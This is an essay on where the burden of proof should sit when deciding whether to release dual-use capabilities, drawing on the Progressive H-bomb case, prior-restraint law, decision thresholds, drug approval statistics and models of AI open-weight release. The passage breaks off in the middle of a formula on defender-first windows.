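# Where the Burden of Proof Sits When Deciding to Release a Risky Capability

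## What a burden of proof does in a release decision

Some research results and technologies are dual-use, meaning people can use them for good or harm. A laboratory finding about a virus may help vaccine designers and also someone who wants to start an outbreak. A description of a software flaw can help engineers repair it or criminals exploit it. Whoever holds such a capability must decide whether to release it, usually before anyone knows how dangerous that would be. A burden of proof is a rule for making this decision under uncertainty. Under a publish default, the holder releases the capability unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Under a withhold default, the holder withholds it unless someone shows that it is safe enough.

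### The *Progressive* case

Both rules came up in an American lawsuit. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how the hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its accuracy. Its author, the freelance writer Howard Morland, said all his material came from unclassified sources. The officials replied that parts of the article were secret, offered to help rewrite them, and asked the magazine not to print it as it stood. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer told them the magazine would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order. The government sued the next day. Judge Robert Warren's findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) set out these events. He issued a temporary order blocking the article on March 9 and heard arguments on March 26.

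The lawyer's message states the publish default. Congress had written the opposite rule for one subject, the design of atomic weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information on that subject is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even someone who has never seen a government file, until officials declassify it. This rule is usually called "born secret", as MTSU's encyclopedia entry on the case, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, explains. Both defaults applied to the manuscript, so Warren had to decide which one prevailed.

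Much of the argument concerned marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. The magazine held that any diligent reader could find the same facts, and that other countries had them or could get them. The government conceded that some of the facts were public but argued that nobody had combined them before. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the central concepts were not in the public literature. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a group of imaginative scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some failed approaches, and only five countries had the weapon some 26 years after the first American test. On his account, the added harm was that some government would get the bomb sooner.

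He then weighed the two possible mistakes. A mistaken ruling against the magazine "will seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights". A mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He reasoned that voters can repeal a bad law and a higher court can correct a judge, but nobody can correct a mistake that kills people, a difference he called the "disparity of risk". He admitted that wise and patriotic experts held opposite opinions on the facts, but he ruled for the government. Before ruling, he offered the parties ten days with a panel of five mediators. No mediation followed, and he issued a preliminary injunction, which would hold until a full trial.

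There was no full trial. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway. Then Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, wrote another letter about the bomb, which the *Madison Press Connection* published in full in September. The Justice Department gave up one day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The magazine's editor told reporters that the six months had cost it $150,000 in legal fees and that more bills were coming. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in a bare order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

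Hansen's letter was a substitute, meaning another way to get a comparable capability while the original is withheld. Its appearance suggests that the marginal risk Warren was guarding against did not last long. The lawsuit itself may have shortened that time, since the Argonne physicists complained that the government's own sworn statements had in effect confirmed that Morland was right. The letter does not prove that Warren misjudged the danger, because a hobbyist's rougher account may be less useful to a weapons program than Morland's, and nobody has a good way of measuring the difference.

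### Who loses when the evidence is close

In *Schaffer v. Weast*, Sandra Day O'Connor (2005), writing for the US Supreme Court, distinguished two meanings of "burden of proof". The burden of production is the duty to present evidence on a question, and it can shift between the sides during a case. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the evidence does not settle the question.

Brian Schaffer's case shows how much can depend on the burden of persuasion. His parents thought the schooling their county offered him for his learning disabilities was inadequate, and they wanted the county to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden of persuasion on the parents, and ruled for the county. A federal court then said the burden belonged to the county. The administrative judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled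 for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, who lost.

O'Connor thought that very few lawsuits end in a true tie. Release decisions probably produce more ties, because the evidence concerns what strangers will do with a capability they do not yet have. Often the problem is worse than a tie because the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that nobody can defend a single probability of danger, only a range.

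She put the burden on the parents for the usual reason, that whoever wants to change the present state of affairs should have to justify the change. That works less well for a release, because the present state of affairs can be described in two ways. The magazine wants the change if the present state is that the article is unpublished, but the government wants it if the present state is that magazines are free to print what they like. People who disagree about the default are often disagreeing about which of these is the baseline, and evidence about danger won't settle that.

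A burden of proof also comes with a standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a wage dispute, summarizes the standards in American civil law. The usual standard is preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, which splits the risk of error about equally between the two sides. Courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in a few kinds of cases, such as when the government wants to strip someone of citizenship or permanently end a parent's rights. A higher standard protects the side without the burden by accepting more mistakes against the side that carries it.

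### Why US courts resist stopping publication in advance

A prior restraint is an order that forbids publication in advance, and American judges treat it with more suspicion than punishment after publication. In the leading case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of decisions on Vietnam. The U.S. Supreme Court held that there is a heavy presumption against any such order and that the government had not met its "heavy burden".

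The separate opinions show what that burden requires. Justice Byron White was confident that publication would substantially damage public interests, but voted to allow it. Justice Potter Stewart believed that the government was right about some of the documents but could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice William Brennan objected that the government's whole case rested on what "could," "might," or "may" happen. White and Stewart both expected harm but still ruled for the newspapers, because expecting harm did not meet the standard.

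The justices had several reasons for setting the burden so high. White pointed out that prosecutors could still bring criminal charges after publication, so the government had another remedy if the court refused to block it. He also worried that rulings on sealed evidence would give later courts little guidance. Stewart thought an informed public was perhaps the only effective check on a president's power over defense and foreign affairs, and a censor withholds the information that the public would need. Another reason is how quickly a prior restraint takes effect. Harry Blackmun (1994), in *CBS Inc. v. Davis*, let a television network broadcast footage from inside a meat-packing plant after a state court had forbidden it for fear that the plant would lose customers. Quoting an earlier decision, he wrote that a threat of later punishment "chills" speech, whereas a prior restraint "freezes"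 it at once, before any appeal. The plant could sue for damages, he said, and a court should step in early only if the harm is both great and certain.

Warren wrote that the government had passed this test in the *Progressive* case. He had some grounds for distinguishing the Pentagon Papers, because they were history rather than weapon design and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act covered them. His findings are harder to reconcile with the test. He found that the article "could" let a medium-sized nation move faster and "could materially reduce the time" that certain countries needed, and Brennan had objected to those verbs. Brennan left room for suppressing information that would set off a nuclear holocaust, but he wanted proof that publication would cause it. Warren seems to have let the size of the harm make up for doubt about its likelihood, which may be a sensible way to decide but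 is a lower standard of proof than the one he said he was applying.

### The four settings of a default

"Publish unless someone shows danger" therefore leaves a good deal open. So does "withhold until someone shows safety", a common summary of the precautionary principle. To know how either rule will behave, one needs the answers to four questions:

1. Who must bring evidence?
2. How strong must it be?
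3. What happens if nobody brings any?
4. Can anyone reopen the decision?

Brennan and Warren both put the burden of proof on the government, but they disagreed about how strong its evidence had to be and what should happen before that evidence was in. Warren made the magazine wait while the government substantiated its claim, so for seventeen days a publish default worked in practice as a withhold default. Brennan had written that even a temporary stop of this kind violates the Constitution.

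The side with the burden of production may also bring evidence that its opponents cannot see, which makes it hard for them to respond. The government carried that burden in the *Progressive* case, but much of what it produced was secret. Morland and the editors refused security clearances, which would have bound them to silence, and so could not attend the closed hearings. MTSU notes that when they later asked Warren to lift the injunction, his reply was classified and they could not read it.

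Withhold defaults vary just as widely. Suppose two agencies both say they will release nothing until the applicant shows it is safe. One requires only a plausible two-page self-assessment, treats thirty days of official silence as approval, and hears appeals. The other demands tests by an independent laboratory, wants near certainty, treats silence as refusal, and never reconsiders a case. The lenient agency would probably let more through than Warren did under a publish default.

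### Four fields

In a brief to Warren's court, the Federation of American Scientists predicted similar conflicts over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms). Four fields now routinely face such decisions.

In the life sciences, funders, universities and journals can each ask whether an experiment on a pathogen or toxin could help someone do harm. Journals come last, and they normally publish a paper unless an editor, a reviewer or an official objects.

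In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately. This creates a defender-first window, a period when selected defenders have the information before the public does. The window ends on a set date, often after 90 days, and the researcher then publishes the flaw whether or not a fix exists.

Governments keep export control lists of dual-use goods, software and technical data, and exporters need a license to send listed items to certain countries. For the most sensitive destinations, officials may apply a presumption of denial, which means they reject an application unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it.

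Developers of AI models often use staged release, in which they give access to more people or loosen restrictions over time. Some instead publish open weights, which means that anyone can download the model's numerical parameters. The developer cannot recall them afterward.

| Field | Who brings evidence | How strong | If nobody brings any | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-science publication | Whoever objects to the paper | Seldom fixed; a judgment of risk against benefit | The paper appears | Authors can revise a held paper; nobody can recall a printed one |
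| Vulnerability disclosure | The finder, that the flaw is real; the maker, for any delay | A working demonstration is usually enough | The finder publishes at the deadline | The finder can extend the deadline, but only before publishing |
| Export licensing | The applicant, for a listed item | Varies with destination and user | No license | Applicants can appeal or reapply; officials can revoke a license, but not recover knowledge already sent |
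| Staged AI release | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer's own thresholds | The developer decides | The developer can narrow hosted access, but not open weights |

These are the usual settings, but a single field can contain opposite ones. A 2026 White House policy on pathogen research covers federal funding but not publication. Researchers must identify potentially harmful work and assess its risks and benefits before they apply for a grant, and an independent board reviews projects that may make a pathogen more dangerous, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language report. The default is therefore to withhold funding, while the field's journals mostly publish by default. The policy bars funding outright for seven categories of experiment, so applicants in those categories have no burden to meet. Its standard of proof is less clear. Even some scientists who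 favor tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who supports stricter oversight, said the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. The text allows either outcome because it leaves the standard of proof open.

### Why release is harder to undo

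The question about reopening differs from the others because its answer depends partly on physical facts that no agency controls. Release creates copies that can't all be recalled. Once subscribers had the November issue of *The Progressive*, no judge could have withdrawn Morland's article, and the same is true of a published description of an unrepaired flaw or a file of model weights on thousands of disks. A decision to withhold can be reversed later, and Morland's readers got the article after waiting about half a year.

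The asymmetry has exceptions. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can partly take back a release by ending access, but not what users have already learned from it. Some withholding is also final. In 1975, Justice Blackmun, acting alone for the U.S. Supreme Court, considered a gag order on press reports of a criminal case. He wrote that for the days already lost, "delay itself is a final decision", and observed that suppressed news grows older while other events crowd in on it.

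## What each mistake costs and what waiting buys

Judge Warren allowed the size of a harm to make up for doubt about its likelihood. If someone can put numbers on the harm, the benefit and the probability, simple arithmetic shows how much doubt the size of the harm can make up for. The numbers are usually rough and the evidence is sometimes ambiguous, but the arithmetic still helps show which disagreements matter.

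### The release threshold

Suppose a capability is either safe or dangerous, and its holder puts the probability of danger at p. Release brings a benefit B if the capability is safe and a harm H if it is dangerous. Withholding brings neither, so its value is zero. The expected value of release is

(1 − p)B − pH

and this is positive when

p < B / (B + H).

That fraction is the release threshold. If B is 1 and H is 99, the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. A holder who is 98% sure the capability is safe should still withhold it, because a 2% chance of losing 99 outweighs a 98% chance of gaining 1.

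B and H both measure differences from what would happen without the release. H is also a net figure, with any good that a dangerous capability does subtracted from the harm. If people can already find most of the material elsewhere, B and H both shrink. This lowers the stakes, but it moves the threshold only if B and H shrink by different proportions, so the material's availability elsewhere is a weaker argument for release than it sounds.

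The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. When they are equal, the threshold is 50%, which matches the preponderance standard in ordinary civil cases. When H is nine times B, it is 10%. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow applies this point to criminal trials in *Burden of Proof* (2012). Lawyers usually justify the demanding standard of proof there by the high stakes, which also make wrongful acquittals worse. If wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals both get worse by the same factor, the threshold does not change. By the same reasoning, a more powerful capability warrants a lower threshold only if its possible harm grows faster than its possible benefit.

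### When a test can change the decision

Suppose the threshold is still 1% and the holder starts with p at 5%. An available test detects 80% of dangerous capabilities and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such capabilities, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test misses 10 of the dangerous ones and clears 855 of the safe ones. Of the 865 that pass, 10 are dangerous, so a clean result lowers p to about 1.2%, still above the threshold.

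That is still above the threshold, and an alarm would raise p to about 30%, so the holder should withhold whatever the result. The test was therefore not worth running for this decision, even though it cut the estimated danger by more than three quarters.

With 90% detection, the test misses 5 of the 50. A clean result then leaves p at about 0.6%, so release is the better choice. Releasing every capability that passes gains 855 and loses 5 × 99 = 495, a net gain of 360 over the thousand, or 0.36 for each capability tested. Release becomes the better choice once the detection rate exceeds about 83%.

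Reducing false alarms would not have made the weaker test good enough. Even with no false alarms, 10 of the 960 capabilities that passed would be dangerous, slightly more than 1%. When the harm is large compared with the benefit, the decision depends mostly on the rate of misses. That rate is also harder to measure than the rate of false alarms, because measuring it requires a supply of capabilities already known to be dangerous. This is a particular difficulty when testing AI models.

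The decision also depends on the starting estimate. A holder who started at 4% instead of 5% could run the weaker test, get a clean result, lower the estimate to about 0.9%, and release. Two people can therefore agree about the test, the result, the benefit and the harm, but still disagree about release because their starting estimates differ by one percentage point, a difference neither can justify very well.

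### Where the two defaults disagree

If everyone agreed on p and both defaults used the release threshold, the choice of default would hardly matter. In a footnote on licensing, Kaplow calls the default in his basic model "immaterial" because it only settles ties. Real defaults matter because each requires one side to prove something, and the standards for proving danger and proving safety rarely set the same threshold for p.

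Suppose that under the publish default an objector must show that danger is more likely than not. Under the withhold default, the holder must show that p is below 0.1%. With B at 1 and H at 99, the two rules work out like this:

| Probability of danger | Publish default | Withhold default | Expected value of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Release | Release | +0.95 |
| 0.5% | Release | Withhold | +0.50 |
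| 20% | Release | Withhold | −19 |
| 60% | Withhold | Withhold | −59 |

The rules lead to opposite decisions everywhere between 0.1% and 50%. From 0.1% to 1%, the withhold default is wrong, and each mistake forgoes at most 0.9. From 1% to 50%, the publish default is wrong, and a single mistake can lose as much as 49 in expectation.

The publish default is less reckless than this suggests if high-risk cases are rare. Suppose 98 of 100 capabilities in the band have a 0.5% probability of danger and the other two have 20%. The publish default loses 38 on the two, but the withhold default forgoes 49 on the other 98, so it does worse overall. If H were only 1, the release threshold would be 50% and the publish default would be right across the whole band. A general argument for either default is therefore of limited use without some view of the mix of cases and the ratio of harm to benefit.

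### How much evidence is enough

Rudner, a philosopher of science, came to a similar conclusion about research itself in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How sure we need to be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". People want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, for the hypothesis that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked themselves the question in that form.

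Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. According to the argument from inductive risk, scientists must weigh the consequences of error to decide how much evidence is enough, so they cannot keep value judgments out of their work.

One reply is that scientists should report p and leave B and H to whoever makes the decision. Rudner answered that reporting p means accepting that p is the right figure, which requires another judgment about whether the evidence is sufficient. His answer seems a little hasty, since a scientist can report a rough figure and say how rough it is. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

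Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that many of the judgments behind a scientific result come long before anyone reports a probability, and the people who use the result never see them. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined their livers for tumors. Pathologists have evaluated the same slides from the female rats at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. They got different tumor counts each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some of the slides and decided by majority vote.

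A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then set limits that are too loose, but calling every doubtful slide malignant will impose unnecessary costs on industry. The usual remedy is to hide each animal's dose from the pathologist, but here the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so an expert could tell which animals had received them. Maine relaxed its dioxin rule after the third reading of the slides.

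The study was also too small to detect some risks. With 50 female rats at each dose, an extra cancer in one animal out of a hundred would not show up. The researchers saw no significant increase at the lowest dose, which could mean either that the dose was safe or that 50 rats were too few to reveal the harm. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe dose exists set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. Studying more animals would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study with 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

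In release decisions, p therefore already reflects someone's attitude to error, so the same harm can count twice. If a reviewer rounds every doubtful finding up to "dangerous" because the harm would be terrible, and an official then applies a 1% threshold for the same reason, the combined rule is stricter than either of them intended. It would be safer for the reviewer to report how many findings were doubtful and what p would be under each reading. Douglas adds that values affect how much evidence to require, but wanting a result to be true is still no argument for it.

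### What a standard changes before any review

The threshold formula treats the supply of capabilities as fixed: somebody already has one, and somebody else decides about it. Kaplow's central argument is that a standard of proof also changes what people attempt. His basic case is legal liability for past conduct. If courts require less evidence to hold people liable, fewer people do harmful things (deterrence), but fewer also do harmless things that a court might mistake for harmful ones (chilling). The best standard depends on how much deterrence and chilling it produces, which has almost nothing to do with whether the particular defendant is more likely than not to have done wrong.

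The threshold formula fits better when the decision is whether to permit a future activity. He notes that whoever grants driving licenses should want more certainty about an applicant who will carry hazardous cargo than about an ordinary driver. But permission requirements also affect what people do before they apply. Students invest years in medical training that is worth much less without a license, and drug companies choose their research knowing that they will need approval.

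Suppose a project costs 4 to develop and test and would earn its developer 10 if permitted. With a 60% chance of permission, the developer expects to earn 6 and goes ahead. A stricter standard that cuts the chance to 30% lowers the expected earnings to 3, and the developer never starts. No reviewer sees the project, so it does not appear in any count of wrongful refusals.

Some of the projects abandoned under a strict standard would have been dangerous, and stopping those early is an advantage because nobody then has to keep the results secret. But the developers who carry on are the ones with the most to gain privately, and their work may not be what would do the public the most good. An academic with a useful result and no budget for a safety case will probably drop out before a company with a profitable product.

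Kaplow also shows that simple counts of mistakes can be misleading. Demanding stronger proof of guilt may lead courts to punish more innocent people, because more people will then risk the harmless conduct that sometimes gets them into court. Similarly, a review board that became more lenient might wrongly refuse more projects because more researchers applied. He does not measure any of these effects, and he says the evidence needed to do so is not readily available.

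### Drug approval, where someone priced both mistakes

Drug approval is a case of withholding by default for which the data are unusually good. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and approval depends largely on randomized trials. By convention, a trial is designed so that a drug that does not work has at most a 2.5% chance of approval and one that works has about an 80% chance. Neither figure depends on the disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that both figures came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, so drugs have in a sense been held to a standard meant for products like Rudner's belt buckles.

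Montazerhodjat and Lo scored the harm from each mistake on a scale where death counts as 1. Wrongly approving a useless drug scored 0.07 per patient, a figure from national data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. For wrongly rejecting a good drug, they used the harm the disease does under existing treatments, estimated from deaths and years lived with disability. This came to 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They also counted harm from the trial itself, because some participants take a useless drug and every extra participant delays a good one for everybody else. They assumed that half of the drugs entering such trials work, then looked for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

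*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the best limit on wrongful approvals at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The earlier working paper version covers 25 leading causes of death. Its best limit was above 2.5% for 20 of them and below 2.5% for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. The last column below applies the threshold formula to the working paper's values, with the burden of the disease as B and 0.07 as H.

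| Disease | Cost of wrongly rejecting a good drug | Best limit on approving useless drugs | Approve if the chance that the drug is useless is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 79% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 59% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 42% |

The limit, in the second-to-last column, is the share of useless drugs that would get through the trial. The last column shows how doubtful a single drug can be after its trial before approving it does more harm than good. For a patient with pancreatic cancer, even a drug that is probably useless may be worth trying, because the disease is so much worse than the typical side effect.

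The harm values are open to challenge, because every drug gets the same 0.07 although a harsh chemotherapy must do more damage than an average treatment. The analysis also assumes that half of all candidates work, which could stop being true under the rule it recommends. If companies knew that more than a quarter of useless pancreatic cancer drugs would pass, they might bring weaker candidates to trial, which is Kaplow's point again. The best limit would then be tighter than the calculation suggests.

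Drug approval is only partly comparable to other releases. The side effects of a drug fall mostly on people who chose to take it, and a regulator can pull it from the market. A published method for making a pathogen more dangerous can hurt people who had no say, and nobody has disease statistics from which to estimate that harm. But the drug example is still a warning against uniform standards. Even with excellent data, a single conventional figure was about ten times too strict for one disease and about twice too lenient for another.

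The FDA can accept a higher risk that a drug will prove ineffective when patients are seriously ill and have run out of alternatives, as the UCLA Anderson Review explains. But the older convention of calibrating trials to the rate of wrongful approvals persists. In January 2026 the agency issued draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. A commentary, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), notes with some disappointment that this calibration is still the first design approach listed. Incentives may explain part of this. FEE's opinion article *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that people harmed by a bad drug are identifiable and make the news, whereas nobody can name the people who died because a good drug never reached them. If that is right, officials will tend to be stricter than the harm to patients would justify when the default is to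 withhold approval.

### What waiting buys

Besides releasing a capability or withholding it for good, the holder can usually wait and find out more. Two papers from 1974, one by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, worked out the value of waiting when one option is irreversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, defines their idea as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

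Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner could put off the road and still build it later, but couldn't restore the old forest once it was destroyed. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no particular aversion to risk. This is because the averages don't reflect that keeping the forest leaves the road available.

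Release has the same structure. Take a capability with p at 1%, B at 1 and H at 50. Its p is below the release threshold of about 2%, and releasing it now is worth 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49. Now suppose an investigation would establish for certain whether the capability is dangerous. The holder would release it only if it proved safe, which happens 99% of the time, and would never cause the harm. Waiting is therefore worth 0.99 minus the loss from the delay, which is better than immediate release if that loss is less than 0.50, or about half the benefit.

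That allows quite a long investigation, since a six-month delay would lose about a twentieth of a benefit that arrives evenly over ten years. An investigation can be worth the wait even if its answer is uncertain, as most are. The test with 90% detection and 10% false alarms would make waiting worth about 0.84 before subtracting the loss from delay, so the holder should accept a delay that loses up to about 0.35.

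Passing the release threshold is therefore not enough to justify releasing today. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, makes the same point about investments and ecosystems, where postponing can be the best choice even when going ahead has a positive expected value. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, says a firm should commit to a project only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

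Delay has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime. If nobody investigates, then after a year p is still 1%, and the holder faces the same gamble but has lost a year of benefits. The OECD chapter accepts that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. A withhold default with no research budget and no access for investigators gives up benefits like any other delay but has no option value.

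In some cases, only the irreversible step produces the information one would wait for. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the argument for waiting can then disappear, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Whoever holds the capability might then learn more from a small trial than from waiting, if the trial can be small enough to stop.

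Delay can also do lasting harm. The OECD chapter's example is climate policy, where waiting for better science may save money on unnecessary controls, but the planet keeps warming and some of the damage is permanent. The same problem arises when a finding about a virus would help vaccine designers during an epidemic. Deaths that occur while reviewers deliberate are as permanent as deaths from misuse, and should be counted as harm from waiting. In the example with H at 50, once those losses exceed about half the benefit, the holder should release now and accept the 1% risk.

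Waiting is also much less useful if others release something comparable first. The harm then happens anyway, and the holder has given up months of benefit to assess a risk that it can no longer prevent by waiting.

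## Whom withholding delays

Withholding a capability protects only against people who have no substitute for it. Any newspaper reader could get Charles Hansen's letter on the hydrogen bomb, but many substitutes reach some people sooner than others. A state laboratory may be able to repeat a piece of research, steal it or buy something similar, while a hospital's security staff may have to wait for public release. Withholding can then delay the hospital longer than the state.

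### What attackers and defenders gain from publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when published research helps attackers more than defenders. Publication helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The people who gain most are therefore in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what is released, since finished code helps people who could not have written it and model weights help people who could not have paid to train the model.

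Defenders may also have the knowledge already. If they don't, publication helps them only if a defense is possible, someone develops it, and it is easy to distribute. Software flaws generally meet all three conditions. Engineers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it over the internet. Attackers could often have found the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret gives little protection. This is much of the argument for publishing flaws after a deadline.

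In other fields, publication seems to help defenders less. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help people protect themselves from a nuclear bomb.

The comparison with software mattered because people in AI were already relying on it. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also used ideas from that field. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that an attacker could do the same, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

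Shevlane and Dafoe warned against carrying these lessons over to AI, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people will keep recognizing each other by voice because it usually works. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases. The warning seems weaker for AI models that find flaws in software, because people can fix those flaws, though the software stays vulnerable until they do.

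They also rejected the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. They advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every group can point to the others and all of them publish. This is good advice where researchers can agree on a norm, but it helps less when a competitor will publish regardless.

### Measuring what a release adds

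Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure for judging open-weight AI models. An analyst should:

1. name the threat and the people behind it;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the existing defenses;
4. present evidence of what open models add;
5. ask how easily people could defend against the addition;
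6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use AI too. They judged it considerable for nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because open models let non-experts make such images of a specific person and anyone can remove the safeguards.

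Kapoor and colleagues point out that an incomplete study does not show that a risk is low. The decision whether to release therefore depends on who has the burden of persuasion.

The cybersecurity judgment is now out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. By October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The procedure of comparing a model with what people can already use has held up better than the finding, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not do this systematically.

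Kapoor and colleagues also admitted that their procedure cannot settle a release decision, because it leaves out the benefits of release and the harms of withholding.

### A model of who waits longest

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) includes that drawback in a mathematical model in which a laboratory already has a dual-use AI model and must choose how to release it. Three groups would use it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, can pursue substitutes if the laboratory restricts access. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are numerous and scattered, and many have little money.

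The laboratory has four options. It can keep the model on its own servers or behind an approval process (controlled access). It can give selected defenders the model early and publish the weights later (a defender-first window). Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected defenders this kind of early access. The other two options are to publish the weights immediately, either with default safeguards or with minimal restrictions. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter casual users.

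Under restriction, each group waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that these times are exponential, so a group that has already waited a year is as likely to get a substitute in the next month as it was at the start. A group with a rate of 2 per year waits half a year on average. Theft, independent development, foreign releases and access bought through intermediaries each have a rate, and the group's overall rate is their sum.

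Call the adversaries' rate *a* and the defenders' rate *d*. Access now matters more than access later, so Commey discounts future years at a rate *r*. Under restriction, adversaries can expect

a / (r(a + r))

discounted years of access, and the formula for defenders has *d* in place of *a*. Immediate release would give both groups 1/*r*. The expression increases with *a*, so restriction gives sophisticated adversaries more access than defenders exactly when *a* is greater than *d*.

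Commey's illustrative starting values are 0.95 for *a*, 0.70 for *d* and 0.35 for *r*. With these values, adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. Immediate release would give each group 2.86 discounted years of access. Restriction cuts this to 2.09 for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, so defenders lose more access than adversaries do.

The condition is close to a truism, since whoever finds a substitute sooner has it for longer. It is useful because it identifies what someone would have to measure before claiming that withholding gains time. It doesn't imply that release is better. If defenders find substitutes quickly (*d* = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (*a* = 0.2), release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after one year. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster, release can help them more if the capability is much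 more useful for attack than for defense.

Opportunistic adversaries have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full capability. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that there can be a single threshold for *a* above which publishing the weights is better than controlled access. But if casual misuse is harmful enough, no such threshold exists, and controlled access is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find substitutes.

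At the opposite extreme, a state already has an equivalent model. Withholding then does not hinder that state, but it may deprive the state's targets of help defending themselves. Withholding can still be right, but only because of misuse by others or other lasting harm, and anyone arguing for it should give that as the reason.

### Whether a head start arrives in time

A defender-first window works only if the selected defenders finish deploying their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at a rate *m* and the window lasts *T* years, the chance of this is

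m / (m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)T)).

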